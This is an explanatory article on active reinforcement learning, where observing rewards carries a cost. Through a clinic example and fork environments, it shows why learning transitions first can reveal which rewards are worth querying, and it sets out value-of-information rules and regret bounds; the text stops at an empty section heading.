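# Learning transitions before rewards when rewards cost money to observe

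## What does an agent have to decide when it must pay to see its rewards?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a reward, a number that measures how good the action was, and it gradually learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Most of the theory assumes that the agent sees every reward. In active reinforcement learning, the agent always sees where its action led, but it sees the reward only if it pays a fixed price, called the query cost. Krueger, Evans and colleagues first set out this problem at a workshop in 2016. Their paper *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) remarks in a single sentence that an optimal agent will sometimes learn where its actions lead before it learns anything about rewards. Judging that claim requires knowing how much seeing a reward is worth to the agent.

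### A clinic that pays for its evaluations

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a hypothetical medical trial of two treatments. Both are cheap to give, but having doctors judge whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the two look almost equally good. At some point another evaluation is no longer worth £5,000, but a standard trial design cannot find that point because it does not include the price of an evaluation.

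Suppose also that the clinic sees each patient twice. The patient's condition at a visit is the *state*, and the treatment is the *action*. The *transition function*, written P, gives the probability of each next state after an action in a state. For example, seven in ten feverish patients might have no fever at the second visit after one treatment, but only five in ten after the other. A nurse can observe the next state by taking the patient's temperature. The *reward function*, written R, gives the reward for an action in a state. Here the reward is the overall benefit to the patient, accounting for side effects, and only the doctors' evaluation reveals it.

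A *policy* is a rule that specifies the agent's action in every state. An *episode* is one patient's course from first visit to last, and a new episode starts with the next patient. The *return* is the total the agent collects over time. The states, actions, P, R and episode length make up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

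Schulze and Evans add one item to this list, the query cost c > 0. At the outset the agent knows everything on the list except P and R. At each step t it picks a pair (i, a), where a is an action and i is an indicator that takes the value 0 or 1. The action produces a reward r and a next state, and the agent always sees the next state. If i = 1, the agent also sees the reward and pays c; that is a *query*. If i = 0, it sees a blank. Its return after T steps is

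$$\text{Return}(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \left( r_t - i_t\, c \right).$$

The agent's score includes every reward, whether or not the agent observes it. A bad treatment harms the patient even if nobody evaluates the result, so an agent cannot avoid a low reward by declining to observe it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops seeing rewards, but its task has not changed. In active reinforcement learning, an agent that pays always sees the reward. The paper studies a wider class of problems, in which the agent may have to press a button or enter an area with instruments before it can see a reward, and some rewards always stay hidden.

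It buys only one answer, though. Krueger and colleagues assume that the reward arrives at once and that the agent can ask only about the action it is taking now, in the state it is in now. The clinic cannot buy an evaluation of a treatment that it never gave. An agent that wants to know the reward in some distant state therefore has to get there first, which already makes the transitions matter. (The mirror image of the problem exists too: Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, charge the agent for measuring the next state.)

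The problem's difficulty depends on the size of c relative to the returns at stake. If c is very small, the agent can query at every step and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. If c is so large that better choices could never make up for it, the agent should never query and should act on its initial beliefs. Between these extremes, it has to choose which actions to query, and ordinary algorithms have no rule for this because they assume the agent always sees its reward.

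### Why anyone would charge for a reward

The problem of paying to see rewards arises in tasks where people have to supply them, unlike a video game in which the program prints the score. Krueger and colleagues mention driving in a busy city and holding a conversation, which humans judge by notions such as safety and enjoyment. Writing those notions as a formula in advance may be prohibitively expensive. A person can instead grade the agent's behaviour as it acts, but every grade takes labour.

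A few months earlier, Dario Amodei and colleagues had described a closely related problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), as part of their discussion of scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when good evaluations are scarce. In their version, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes, and it may choose which. They imagine an agent that learns an Atari game from a handful of requests, such as how many points it got on the frame where an enemy ship blew up. Krueger and colleagues gave each request a cost and included that cost in the agent's objective, so the agent decides how many requests to make as well as which ones. The idea borrows from active learning, where an algorithm chooses which data points a human should label. Unlike an active learner, which aims for an accurate model of the labels, this agent aims for a high return and can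 leave much of R unknown.

Christiano and colleagues wrote in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) that an agent's interaction with its environment is often radically cheaper than interaction with humans. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) says their method needed human feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. But they also reported that their computing bill was by then comparable to what they paid non-expert raters, so further savings on feedback would bring diminishing returns. The case for saving on feedback is strongest when the judge is expensive, as a doctor is, or when the agent must act before a judge can look. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (2023), by Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, gives the example of moderating short-lived messages, where the system has to decide at once and an accurate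 verdict on its decision still takes a paid human.

### What an answer is worth

The clinic starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the transition and reward functions it considers possible. After the clinic makes observations, it uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a *posterior*. The *value of information* of an observation is how much it raises expected return by improving later choices.

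For example, suppose each patient comes only once, and the reward is 1 if the treatment succeeds and 0 if it fails. If a success is worth £10,000 to the clinic and an evaluation costs £5,000, then c = 0.5. The old treatment succeeds half the time. The clinic's prior treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the new treatment, so its expected rate is also one half. The clinic gives the new treatment to one patient and pays for the evaluation. After a success, the expected rate rises to 2/3, and the clinic switches, gaining an average of 1/6 for each later patient. After a failure, the expected rate falls to 1/3, so the clinic keeps the old treatment and gains nothing. The two outcomes are equally likely, so with n patients still to come the evaluation is worth n/12 on average, which is more than its cost of 0.5 when n is greater than 6.

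The quantity n/12 is an *expected value of sample information*. Krueger and colleagues' general rule is that an optimal agent queries when this value exceeds c. The rule is correct but easy to misapply by looking only one answer ahead. Suppose the old treatment succeeds 70% of the time instead of 50%. A single success for the new one lifts its expected rate only to 2/3, so no single answer can change what the clinic does next. Judged one answer at a time, a query has no value however many patients are waiting. Yet two successes in a row have a probability of 1/3 and would lift the expected rate to 75%. A plan to test a second patient only if the first test succeeds has an expected loss of about 0.97, of which 0.75 is the cost of queries and the rest is benefit that the test patients forgo. The plan gains 1/60 for each later patient, so it is worthwhile with more than 58 of them. Krueger and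 colleagues warn that greedy agents stop querying too early in this way, because one more data point usually doesn't change which option looks best.

A *Bayes-optimal agent* avoids the trap. It maximises expected total reward minus costs under its prior, taking into account everything it may yet learn and what it would ask next after each possible answer. In Schulze and Evans's test problem, with two treatments that succeed 20% and 80% of the time and a query cost of 0.5, such an agent chooses at random without querying when it has very few trials ahead, but it already queries when it has 12. The optimal plan is hard to compute because a program must work through a number of possible belief states that grows as $n^{2K}$ for K treatments and n steps. For two treatments and 10,000 steps, that is on the order of $10^{16}$ states, even in the easy case where each patient visits the clinic once.

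### Why close calls become expensive

The one-visit clinic is a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem with a single state in which the agent repeatedly picks one of K actions, or arms. The usual illustration, also used in *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025), is a gambler with two biased coins who has to try both to find the better one and loses winnings with every toss of the worse one. Theorists measure the loss as *regret*, which is the agent's query costs plus its expected shortfall in reward against someone who plays the best arm from the start and never queries.

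If the average rewards of the two arms differ by Δ, telling the arms apart takes about 1/Δ² observations, because averaging reduces noise only by the square root of the sample size. In an ordinary bandit, each trial of the worse arm loses Δ in reward, so the whole test loses about 1/Δ. An agent that guesses without testing can lose up to nΔ over n steps. The worst gap for the agent is the one at which these two losses are equal, $\Delta = n^{-1/2}$, and the regret is then about $n^{1/2}$.

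If each observation costs c, the test costs about c/Δ², since the agent pays c even when it plays the better arm. This cost equals nΔ at the worst gap, $(c/n)^{1/3}$, where the regret is about $c^{1/3} n^{2/3}$. With a million steps and c = 1, the regret rises from about 1,000 with free observations to about 10,000, ignoring constants.

The heuristic argument gives the same rate as the proofs. Seldin et al. (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, had already found the 2/3 exponent in a game where the agent can pay to observe any number of arms in each round, including arms it does not play. They also showed that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The exponent therefore comes from the price of observing, even when the agent can observe any arm. Tucker and colleagues proved a lower bound of order $c^{1/3}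 n^{2/3}$ for an agent that can observe only the arm it plays. In their proof, one arm is a coin with a small favourable bias of $(c/n)^{1/3}$, and the others are fair coins. An agent that buys too few observations to identify the biased coin keeps playing the wrong ones, while an agent that buys enough spends an amount of order $c^{1/3} n^{2/3}$ on observations.

These are worst-case rates, and the worst case occurs when the best arms are nearly tied. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) presents algorithms that keep the $n^{2/3}$ guarantee against an adversary, but whose regret grows only logarithmically, or nearly so, when rewards come from a fixed source and there is a clear gap between the best arm and the rest. If a clinic still cannot separate two treatments after 200 patients, it has not seen such a gap, and its best option may well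 be to pick one and stop paying for observations.

### When to ask, if there is only one state

Deciding when to query is simple in a bandit. An agent that doesn't query has the same information at the next step and one fewer step in which to use an answer, so a query that wasn't worth its price before still isn't. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the optimal agent queries for some number of steps and then never again. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, proved that such a two-phase plan loses nothing even when some arms cost more to observe than others.

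Contextual bandits, where a new situation arrives at every step, relax this a little because a later situation may be more informative than the present one. An algorithm by Tucker and colleagues takes advantage of this by querying only when the answer would reduce its uncertainty enough. On a log of news articles from Yahoo's front page, it did as well as a linear model that had all the labels for free. But the article shown to one reader doesn't affect which reader comes next, so the agent's actions still don't influence the situations it faces later.

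In the clinic with two visits, actions affect the patient's next state, so the argument for querying at once no longer holds. An agent that declines to query still sees its patient move from one state to the next, and so reaches the following step knowing more about P. A query that was not worth its cost c may now be worth it, and one that looked attractive may turn out to concern a state that hardly matters. A bandit has no transitions to learn, so it can't be used to study whether an agent ignorant of both P and R should wait to pay for rewards until it has learned where its actions lead.

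## Why does learning the transitions cost no queries, and what does it cost instead?

At the clinic with two visits, each treatment is one time step. The nurse first takes the patient's temperature, then the clinic chooses a treatment and decides whether to pay for an evaluation. Krueger and colleagues place this decision after the choice of action and before the next state appears. When the patient returns, the nurse takes the temperature again, so the clinic sees the next state whether or not it paid for the evaluation.

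Because of this order, the clinic can't wait to see the resulting temperature and then buy evaluations only for the surprising cases. More importantly, paying has no effect on the next state, so a clinic that never buys an evaluation learns where its treatments lead as fast as one that gives the same treatments and buys every evaluation.

### Separate beliefs about transitions and rewards

Write $h_t$ for everything the agent has seen by step t. Suppose its prior treats P and R as independent, meaning that full knowledge of one would leave its beliefs about the other unchanged. Bayes' rule then gives

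$$p(P,R \mid h_t) \;\propto\; \Big[\,p(P)\prod_{k<t} P(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k)\Big] \times \Big[\,p(R)\prod_{k<t,\; i_k=1} R(r_k\mid s_k,a_k)\Big].$$

The bracket for P has a term for every step, while the bracket for R has a term only for steps at which the agent paid to see the reward. In those terms, $R(r \mid s,a)$ is the probability of the reward r. Schulze and Evans treat an unseen reward as a blank that doesn't change the agent's beliefs about rewards. The agent's choices add no terms, because it bases them on what it has already seen. The posterior is again a product, so P and R remain independent and the same argument applies at the next step.

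Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013) proved in *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* that beliefs keep this product form after every update when the agent sees all its rewards. They assumed that beliefs about each state-action pair are independent of beliefs about every other pair, which is more than the split between R and P needs. Krueger and colleagues want an agent to exploit dependencies among rewards, so that it can learn about several pairs from one answer. These dependencies preserve the split as long as none of them connects R with P.

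In practice the agent can keep its beliefs as counts. The usual prior for an unknown set of probabilities is the *Dirichlet distribution*, which gives each possible outcome i a starting number $\alpha_i$. After $N_i$ observations of outcome i, the estimated probability of that outcome is

$$\frac{\alpha_i + N_i}{\sum_j (\alpha_j + N_j)}.$$

With only two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution is called the *Beta distribution*. In one of their tests, Schulze and Evans set every starting number to 0.5, for both transitions and rewards. Suppose the clinic does the same for a new treatment, then gives it to ten feverish patients without buying an evaluation. Eight of them return without a fever, which we'll call next state A. The estimated probability of A rises from 0.5 to 8.5/11, or about 0.77, and the standard deviation of the clinic's belief about it falls from 0.35 to 0.12. The reward is 0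 or 1, as before, and the clinic's estimate of the expected reward is still 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.35. One evaluation of an eleventh patient would move that estimate to 0.75 or 0.25.

The starting numbers affect the estimate but not the split. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) gives 1 for every next state as a common choice when there is no prior knowledge. With that choice, the clinic's estimate would be 9/12, or 0.75.

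Algorithms without a Bayesian prior can keep the same two records. Kazemipour and colleagues give their agent a bonus for visiting pairs it knows little about, with separate parts for transitions and rewards. Each part is inversely proportional to the square root of its own count. Every visit adds to the transition count, but only visits where the agent saw the reward add to the reward count. After a hundred visits, the transition bonus is a tenth of what it was after one, while the reward bonus is unchanged unless the agent saw some rewards.

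### When transitions carry information about rewards

A doctor who read the nurse's charts would probably object to the estimate of 0.5, because eight fevers out of ten have gone, and that is surely some evidence that the treatment helps patients. The objection is fair, and it shows that independence is an assumption about the task that can be wrong.

Suppose instead that the clinic considers two possibilities equally likely. If the new treatment works, it clears 80% of fevers and has an average reward of 0.8. If it doesn't work, it clears 40% of fevers and has an average reward of 0.2. The expected reward again starts at 0.5. The clinic then sees eight of ten fevers clear, which is about 28 times as probable if the treatment works as if it doesn't. The clinic's probability that the treatment works rises to about 97%, and the expected reward rises to 0.78. The clinic has learned a good deal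 about R without paying for any evaluation.

The clinic has learned this only because its prior linked clearing fevers to benefit. If the drug clears fevers but damages the liver, every temperature reading makes the clinic more confident in a false conclusion, and it would need evaluations to discover the error.

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, build a link of this kind into a learning system. They train it on many related tasks and represent each task by a short list of numbers, m, from which neural networks predict both next states and rewards. Observing a transition changes the system's beliefs about m, which can change the rewards it predicts.

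The end of an episode is a common source of such information. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on video games without showing them the score, and found they had to hide the end-of-episode signal too. In Breakout, an artificial reward of 1 for each step the player stays alive is enough to get a high score. An agent with a prior that an early end is bad could therefore learn much of what it needs from transitions alone. This inference depends on the game, however, because an agent does better to end the episode quickly when rewards are negative.

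Even with that signal hidden, Burda and colleagues' agents often scored well by seeking out transitions that they predicted badly. The version with the best features beat random play in 75% of the Atari games. The researchers suggest that designers lay out games so that curiosity leads towards points. In a few games, though, a curious agent did worse than a random one, so a prior that links novelty to reward would sometimes be wrong.

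*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) goes further and uses the ends of episodes as the main evidence about what a person dislikes. In its model, an observer adds up penalties for the agent's behaviour and becomes more inclined to stop it as they accumulate. The agent never sees the penalties, so it estimates them from when the observer stops it.

These links complicate any test of whether an agent should learn transitions before rewards, since an agent that appears to learn only transitions may also be learning the task. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* reports changes to its simulated robotics tasks to keep the environment itself from encoding information about the task.

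### The cost of exploring without queries

An agent that explores without asking pays no query cost, but it may give up reward. Dearden and colleagues measure this loss by comparing the action that the agent tries with the one that currently looks best. Let $q_{s,a}$ be the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Trying a costs

$$\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[q_{s,a'}] - \mathbb{E}[q_{s,a}].$$

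If each patient comes only once, the old treatment succeeds 70% of the time, and the clinic expects the new one to succeed 50% of the time, then giving a patient the new treatment lowers expected reward by 0.2. Doing this for ten patients lowers it by 2, which equals the cost of four evaluations at 0.5 each.

The loss can also be zero. If the clinic expects both treatments to work equally well, it gives up nothing by trying either. An agent that starts with identical beliefs about every reward is often in this position because it has no preferred action. An agent also gives up nothing when it learns the transitions along a route it would have taken anyway. It forgoes substantial reward when it already has a good option and must leave it to find out where other actions lead.

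Exploring first also leaves less time to use the doctors' answers. In the one-visit clinic whose old treatment works half the time, a first evaluation was worth n/12 with n patients still to come, so postponing it by ten patients lowers its value by 10/12, or about 0.83. With two visits per patient, the clinic would at least learn about the transitions during the delay, but fewer patients would remain to benefit from the answers. Zintgraf and colleagues point out more generally that the best balance between exploring and using what one knows depends heavily on the time left.

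How much time exploration takes depends partly on the prior. Dearden and colleagues warn that in a large state space, an agent with a Dirichlet prior can need many observations to learn that most next states are very unlikely. Suppose there are 100 possible next states, each with a starting count of 1, and an action leads to the same state ten times in a row. The estimated probability of that state is still only 11/110, or 0.1. They recommend a *sparse* prior, under which each action is likely to lead to only a few states, so the agent can conclude much sooner that the other states are unlikely.

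How the agent explores also matters. Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that searches a small grid for a hidden goal in episodes of 15 steps. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible squares systematically and by the second episode performs as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. An agent that guesses a goal, walks to it and then guesses again revisits squares it has already ruled out, and needs six episodes. In this example the agent is looking for the reward, but the same kind of waste can occur when an agent learns transitions.

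The agent also risks a bad outcome that it doesn't see. Suppose the old treatment succeeds half the time and the clinic expects the same of the new one, so trying the new one seems to lose nothing. If the new treatment actually succeeds only 20% of the time, giving it to ten patients loses three successes on average, worth £30,000 at £10,000 each. A clinic that saw its rewards would probably notice the failures and stop early, but one that sees only temperatures, and believes they are unrelated to benefit, would have no evidence that it should stop. A Bayes-optimal agent allows for this possibility before it starts exploring, but it can't tell without queries whether the bad outcome is happening.

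Good rewards can go unseen too. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. An agent receives the value of any coin it collects, but it sees that value only if it has first pushed a button, and pushing the button reduces the agent's reward. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, its best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button. An agent that starts with equally high estimates for both coins goes to the small one because it is nearer. Since it sees no reward there, it keeps its high estimate and returns to the same coin. It could learn all the corridor's transitions this way and still not know which coin is worth more.

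### Going back to ask

An agent can query the reward only for its current action in its current state. This rule hardly restricts a clinic that sees each patient once, because both treatments are available for the next patient. It can restrict the clinic much more when each patient visits twice, because an agent that passes through a state without querying and later wants to know a reward there has to reach that state again.

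Suppose all patients arrive with a fever, and the clinic wants ten evaluations of a treatment for patients who still have a fever at the second visit. One of its first-visit treatments clears seven fevers in ten, leaving three patients in ten with a fever, so the clinic needs about 33 patients to get ten evaluations. If it has just used 33 patients to learn the transitions, it has probably already seen ten suitable cases without querying them. At a query cost of 0.5, that saved 5, but the clinic now needs another 33 patients to get its ten evaluations.

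Knowing the transitions does help the clinic reach the state again sooner. The other first-visit treatment clears only five fevers in ten, so the clinic could give that one and find its ten cases among about 20 patients. But more patients would keep their fever, and the clinic may lose reward at the first visit to be able to query at the second. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms leave out the opportunity cost of seeking a state to query it, which they say may be high when chance makes the state hard to reach.

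They impose this restriction because a person on the spot may see things that the agent's description of the state omits. For example, a doctor in the room can notice that a patient is confused, even if the chart records only a temperature. If the description contains everything important, they write, the agent could instead ask about past or hypothetical state-actions, but they leave that case to future work.

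*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* describes a system that asks about past behaviour. It records the agent, cuts clips of one or two seconds from the recordings, and asks people which of two clips they prefer, while the agent carries on acting. To choose its questions, the system draws many pairs of clips and picks those on which its several reward models disagree most, which it could not do if it had to decide at the moment of acting. A clinic could similarly store its patients' test results and send a selection to the doctors later. It wouldn't have to find new patients in the same condition. It also wouldn't have to keep a doctor on call, which Krueger and colleagues count as a separate cost. But the clinic would treat patients in the meantime without the doctors' answers, and it could ask only about conditions that some patient had actually been in.

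Hypothetical questions would remove that last limit. The clinic could write up a case that no patient had yet presented and pay the doctors to judge it. It would no longer need to reach a state before asking about it, which would remove one reason for learning the transitions early. Waiting would only delay the use of the answers. But a clinic that asked before it knew the transitions could easily spend £5,000 on a case that its treatments almost never produce.

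## How does knowing the transitions show which rewards are worth paying for?

Suppose the two-visit clinic has learned its transitions. At the first visit, the fast treatment clears seven fevers in ten and the slow one clears five in ten. At the second visit, patients who still have a fever can again get either treatment, and everyone else gets a check-up. The clinic has not bought any evaluations, so it knows nothing about the rewards, but it can still work out which evaluations could change its choice of treatment.

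### Policies as weights on rewards

The *occupancy* of a state-action pair, written $d^\pi(s,a)$, is how many times per episode the policy π visits that pair, in expectation. At the clinic, it is the share of patients who get a particular treatment in a particular condition at a particular visit. Occupancy depends on the policy and the transitions, but not on the rewards. These are the occupancies for three of the clinic's policies, where "fast, then slow" means the fast treatment at the first visit and the slow one for any fever that remains:

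| Visit, condition and action | Fast, then fast | Fast, then slow | Slow, then fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visit, fever, fast | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First visit, fever, slow | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second visit, fever, fast | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second visit, fever, slow | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second visit, no fever, check-up | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Each visit to a pair brings that pair's average reward, r(s,a). The value of a policy, meaning its expected reward per episode before query costs, is therefore

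$$V^\pi = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

Subtracting the value of a second policy π′ gives

$$V^\pi - V^{\pi'} = \sum_{s,a} \big(d^\pi(s,a) - d^{\pi'}(s,a)\big)\, r(s,a).$$

An agent that knows the transitions can calculate every weight in this sum without querying any rewards. If a weight is zero, the reward it multiplies has no effect on which of the two policies is better.

For example, "fast, then fast" and "fast, then slow" differ in value by 0.3 times the difference between the two second-visit rewards for feverish patients, so the clinic can choose between these policies without evaluating a first-visit treatment or a check-up. Those rewards do matter when it compares "fast, then fast" with "slow, then fast". The first-visit rewards then have weights of 1 and −1, and the check-up has a weight of 0.2 because the fast treatment sends more patients back without a fever.

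A reward can't affect the choice between policies if they all visit its state-action pair equally often, even if rarely. Krueger and colleagues call a state-action pair *unavoidable* if the agent visits it under every policy, and they give the example of the starting board in chess, which occurs exactly once per game. (The example works for a reward that depends only on the board, since a player can avoid any particular opening move by choosing another.) If one patient in twenty comes back with an infection whatever the clinic did, and there is only one way to treat it, then the pair of infection and treatment has an occupancy of 0.05 under every policy.

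An unavoidable reward adds the same amount to every policy's return, so paying to observe it is a waste of money if rewards are independent. Observing it can be useful if the agent believes that rewards are related. For instance, a drug's benefit at a forced first step may predict its benefit at a later step where the clinic has a choice. The forced step would then be a convenient place to observe the reward, since the agent passes through it in every episode.

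### Two forks

Schulze and Evans illustrate the point with two small environments with deterministic transitions. In *Late Fork*, the agent takes N forced actions and then chooses between two final actions. In *Early Fork*, the agent chooses a branch first and then follows it to the end.

With N = 4, Late Fork has six state-action pairs: four forced ones and two at the fork. At a query cost of 0.5, querying each pair once costs 3.0. Policies differ only at the fork, so the agent can query just those two pairs and pay 1.0. This takes two episodes, since the agent can take only one final action per episode. The saving grows with the length of the forced stretch. With N = 10, querying every pair once costs 6.0, while querying the two at the fork still costs 1.0.

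In Early Fork, an agent that knows the transitions perfectly would still need to ask about every pair. The value of each branch is the sum of all the rewards along it, so every reward has a weight of 1 or −1 in the comparison. Knowing the transitions saves queries only in environments where the good policies overlap.

A reward is worth paying to observe only if the policies that might be optimal differ in how often they collect it. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The grid contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and the robot has four moves. It knows that more food is always better, which leaves only two routes that could be optimal. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot needs to ask only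 about the apple and the corn. The robot could reach the pear, and with a different belief about the person's tastes, the pear might be worth asking about. The transitions determine how often each policy visits each state, but the agent also needs some prior knowledge of the rewards to rule policies out.

### How many answers a comparison takes

One answer per pair is enough only if rewards have no noise. Suppose each answer has variance σ², and the agent has n(s,a) answers for each pair. The variance of its estimate of the difference between two policies is then

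$$\sigma^2 \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(d^\pi(s,a) - d^{\pi'}(s,a)\big)^2}{n(s,a)}.$$

For a fixed number of queries, this variance is smallest when each pair's share of the queries is proportional to the size of its difference in occupancy. To compare "fast, then fast" with "slow, then fast", the clinic should therefore buy five times as many evaluations for each first-visit treatment as for each second-visit pair with a weight of 0.2.

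The same sum appears in a limit on what any algorithm can do. Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023), in *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that must find the best policy with a probability of error no greater than δ. They assume that rewards are Gaussian with variance 1 and that all optimal policies have the same occupancies, d\*. They prove that the expected number of episodes is at least

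$$2\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;\min_{\rho}\;\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(d^\pi(s,a)-d^*(s,a)\big)^2}{\rho(s,a)\,\Delta(\pi)^2}.$$

Here ρ gives the occupancies of the agent's exploration, and Δ(π) is how far a worse policy π falls short of the best one. The minimum means that the agent explores as well as it can, and the maximum selects the worse policy that is hardest to reject. A pair that π and the best policy visit equally often adds nothing.

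Suppose the two final actions in Late Fork differ by 0.5 in average reward and δ = 0.05. The bound is then about 68 episodes, however many forced steps come first. In an Early Fork with five steps on each branch and the same total difference of 0.5, the bound is about 339 episodes, because the noise of five rewards adds up. Al-Marjani and colleagues assume that the agent sees every reward, but their argument also gives a minimum number of queries. In Late Fork, the agent needs at least 68 queries, all at the fork. In Early Fork, it needs at least about 1,700, since each of the 339 episodes contributes five.

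The proof compares the true environment with one that has the same transitions but slightly different rewards, chosen so that another policy is best. It therefore measures only the cost of learning rewards. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where learning the transitions matters too. Two policies differ only in two states that the agent rarely reaches, and each policy acts well in a different one of them. Even an agent that knew all the rewards would need to know how often each state comes up to tell which policy is better.

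Narang and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least (1/ε) log(1/(2.4δ)) episodes, where ε sets how rare the two states are. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 212 episodes, while the bound based on rewards alone gives at most 32. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats all these episodes alike, but in active reinforcement learning the agent can use many of them to learn how often it reaches each state, without querying rewards.

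### Pricing a single reward

A difference in occupancy shows that a reward could matter, but not whether seeing it is worth c. To estimate that, Krueger and colleagues compare two imaginary agents, an informed one that knows the reward at (s,a) and an ignorant one that doesn't:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\big[V_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi_{\text{inf}}) - V_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi_{\text{ign}})\big].$$

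Here $\mathcal{M}$ is an environment drawn from the agent's beliefs, and each policy is the best one given what its agent, informed or ignorant, knows. VOI (*value of information*) is the average gain per episode from knowing that one reward.

They propose two versions. In the *greedy* version, the ignorant agent is the real agent as it is now, and the informed agent has also learned the reward in question. In the *omniscient* version, both agents know all the other rewards.

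Suppose the agent is at the end of Late Fork and its beliefs about the two final rewards are independent normal distributions, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An agent that knows neither reward expects 0 from either action. An agent that knows the left-hand reward goes left if it is positive and right otherwise, averaging 0.399, so the greedy value is 0.399. In the omniscient version, both agents also know the right-hand reward. The agent that knows only that reward goes right if it is positive and left otherwise, averaging 0.399, while the agent that knows both takes the larger and averages 0.564, so the omniscient value is the difference, 0.165. If the action is forced, both values are exactly zero.

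The greedy version can also assign zero value to observing rewards that matter. Suppose Early Fork has five rewards on each branch, all between 0 and 1. The agent expects 0.7 from each reward on the left and 0.5 from each on the right, for totals of 3.5 and 2.5. Learning that one reward on the right is 1 would raise the right total only to 3.0, and learning that one on the left is 0 would lower the left total only to 2.8. No single observation can change the decision, so every greedy value is zero, even though the right branch might be worth 5. The omniscient version avoids this because, for some values of the other nine rewards, the choice is close enough for the tenth to decide it.

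Krueger and colleagues turn the estimate into a number of queries:

$$N(s,a) = \frac{k \cdot E \cdot \text{VOI}[R(s,a)]}{c}.$$

N(s,a) is the number of times to query the pair, E is the number of episodes left, c is the query cost, and k is a constant that sets how readily the agent queries. The rule gives a reward more queries if it matters more, if more episodes remain, or if queries cost less, and it gives none to a pair the agent cannot avoid.

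The formula is a rough guide, as they acknowledge. VOI is the value of knowing the average reward exactly, while a query returns only one noisy sample of it. Multiplying both sides by c shows that, with k = 1, the agent may spend as much on queries as perfect knowledge would earn it, which can be far too much. Suppose the right action is known to be worth 0, the left one has the normal prior above, 4,096 episodes remain, and c = 10. The formula allows 163 queries of the left action. But if each answer has a noise variance of 1, n answers capture a fraction $\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$ of the value of perfect knowledge. Ignoring the few episodes that the queries take up, the eighth answer is worth about 12 and the ninth less than 10, so the agent should plan to buy eight. With c = 1, it should plan to buy 28, while the formula allows 1,634. An agent that recalculates VOI as answers come in will usually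 stop well short of the formula's initial limit.

The formula also values each pair separately. At the end of Late Fork, the two greedy values add up to 0.798, but knowing both rewards is worth only 0.564, because learning one makes the other less useful. In the Early Fork example, the formula underestimates instead, giving ten pairs a value of zero each even though learning a set of their rewards together has positive value. Finally, the formula ignores what it takes to reach a pair, which is nothing at a fork the agent passes in every episode.

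### What happened in small tests

Krueger and colleagues tested the rule in three small environments. The first was a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end. The second, called *long-Y*, also had length 10. Like Late Fork, it had a long forced stretch that split at the end, so only the last two states were worth querying. The third was a 4×4 grid with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. They used query costs of 1 and 10 and ran each agent for 4,096 episodes, with k = 1.

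All the agents chose actions by *posterior sampling*. At the start of each episode, an agent drew one reward function from its posterior and followed the best policy for that function. The agents differed only in when they queried. The simplest baseline queried each pair up to 25 times, a limit the researchers had tuned by hand in earlier experiments. Another group of agents simulated the remaining episodes under several limits and picked the one that did best. These agents adapted to the query cost and the time left, but applied the same limit to every pair.

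On long-Y, the value-of-information agents did better because they didn't pay for unavoidable states. On the chain, the agents that simulated different limits did better, and the grid gave similar results. The value-of-information agents collected more reward on the chain, but they spent more than the difference on queries. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a smaller k might help, which fits the arithmetic above.

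Those agents also made relatively few queries in the early episodes, when answers are most useful. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to estimating each VOI from a single sampled environment. Knowing a reward may be worthwhile on average but make no difference in most of the environments an agent might sample. The researchers expect more samples to lead to earlier queries.

An agent that never queried did remarkably well on the chain when the query cost was 10. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the task and to a prior that was optimistic about rewards. They also warn that their results are not a rigorous evaluation of their algorithms. The long-Y result shows that knowing the transitions can save queries. But because the agents knew them from the start, it doesn't test whether an agent without that knowledge should learn the transitions before querying rewards.

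### Accurate rewards or a good policy

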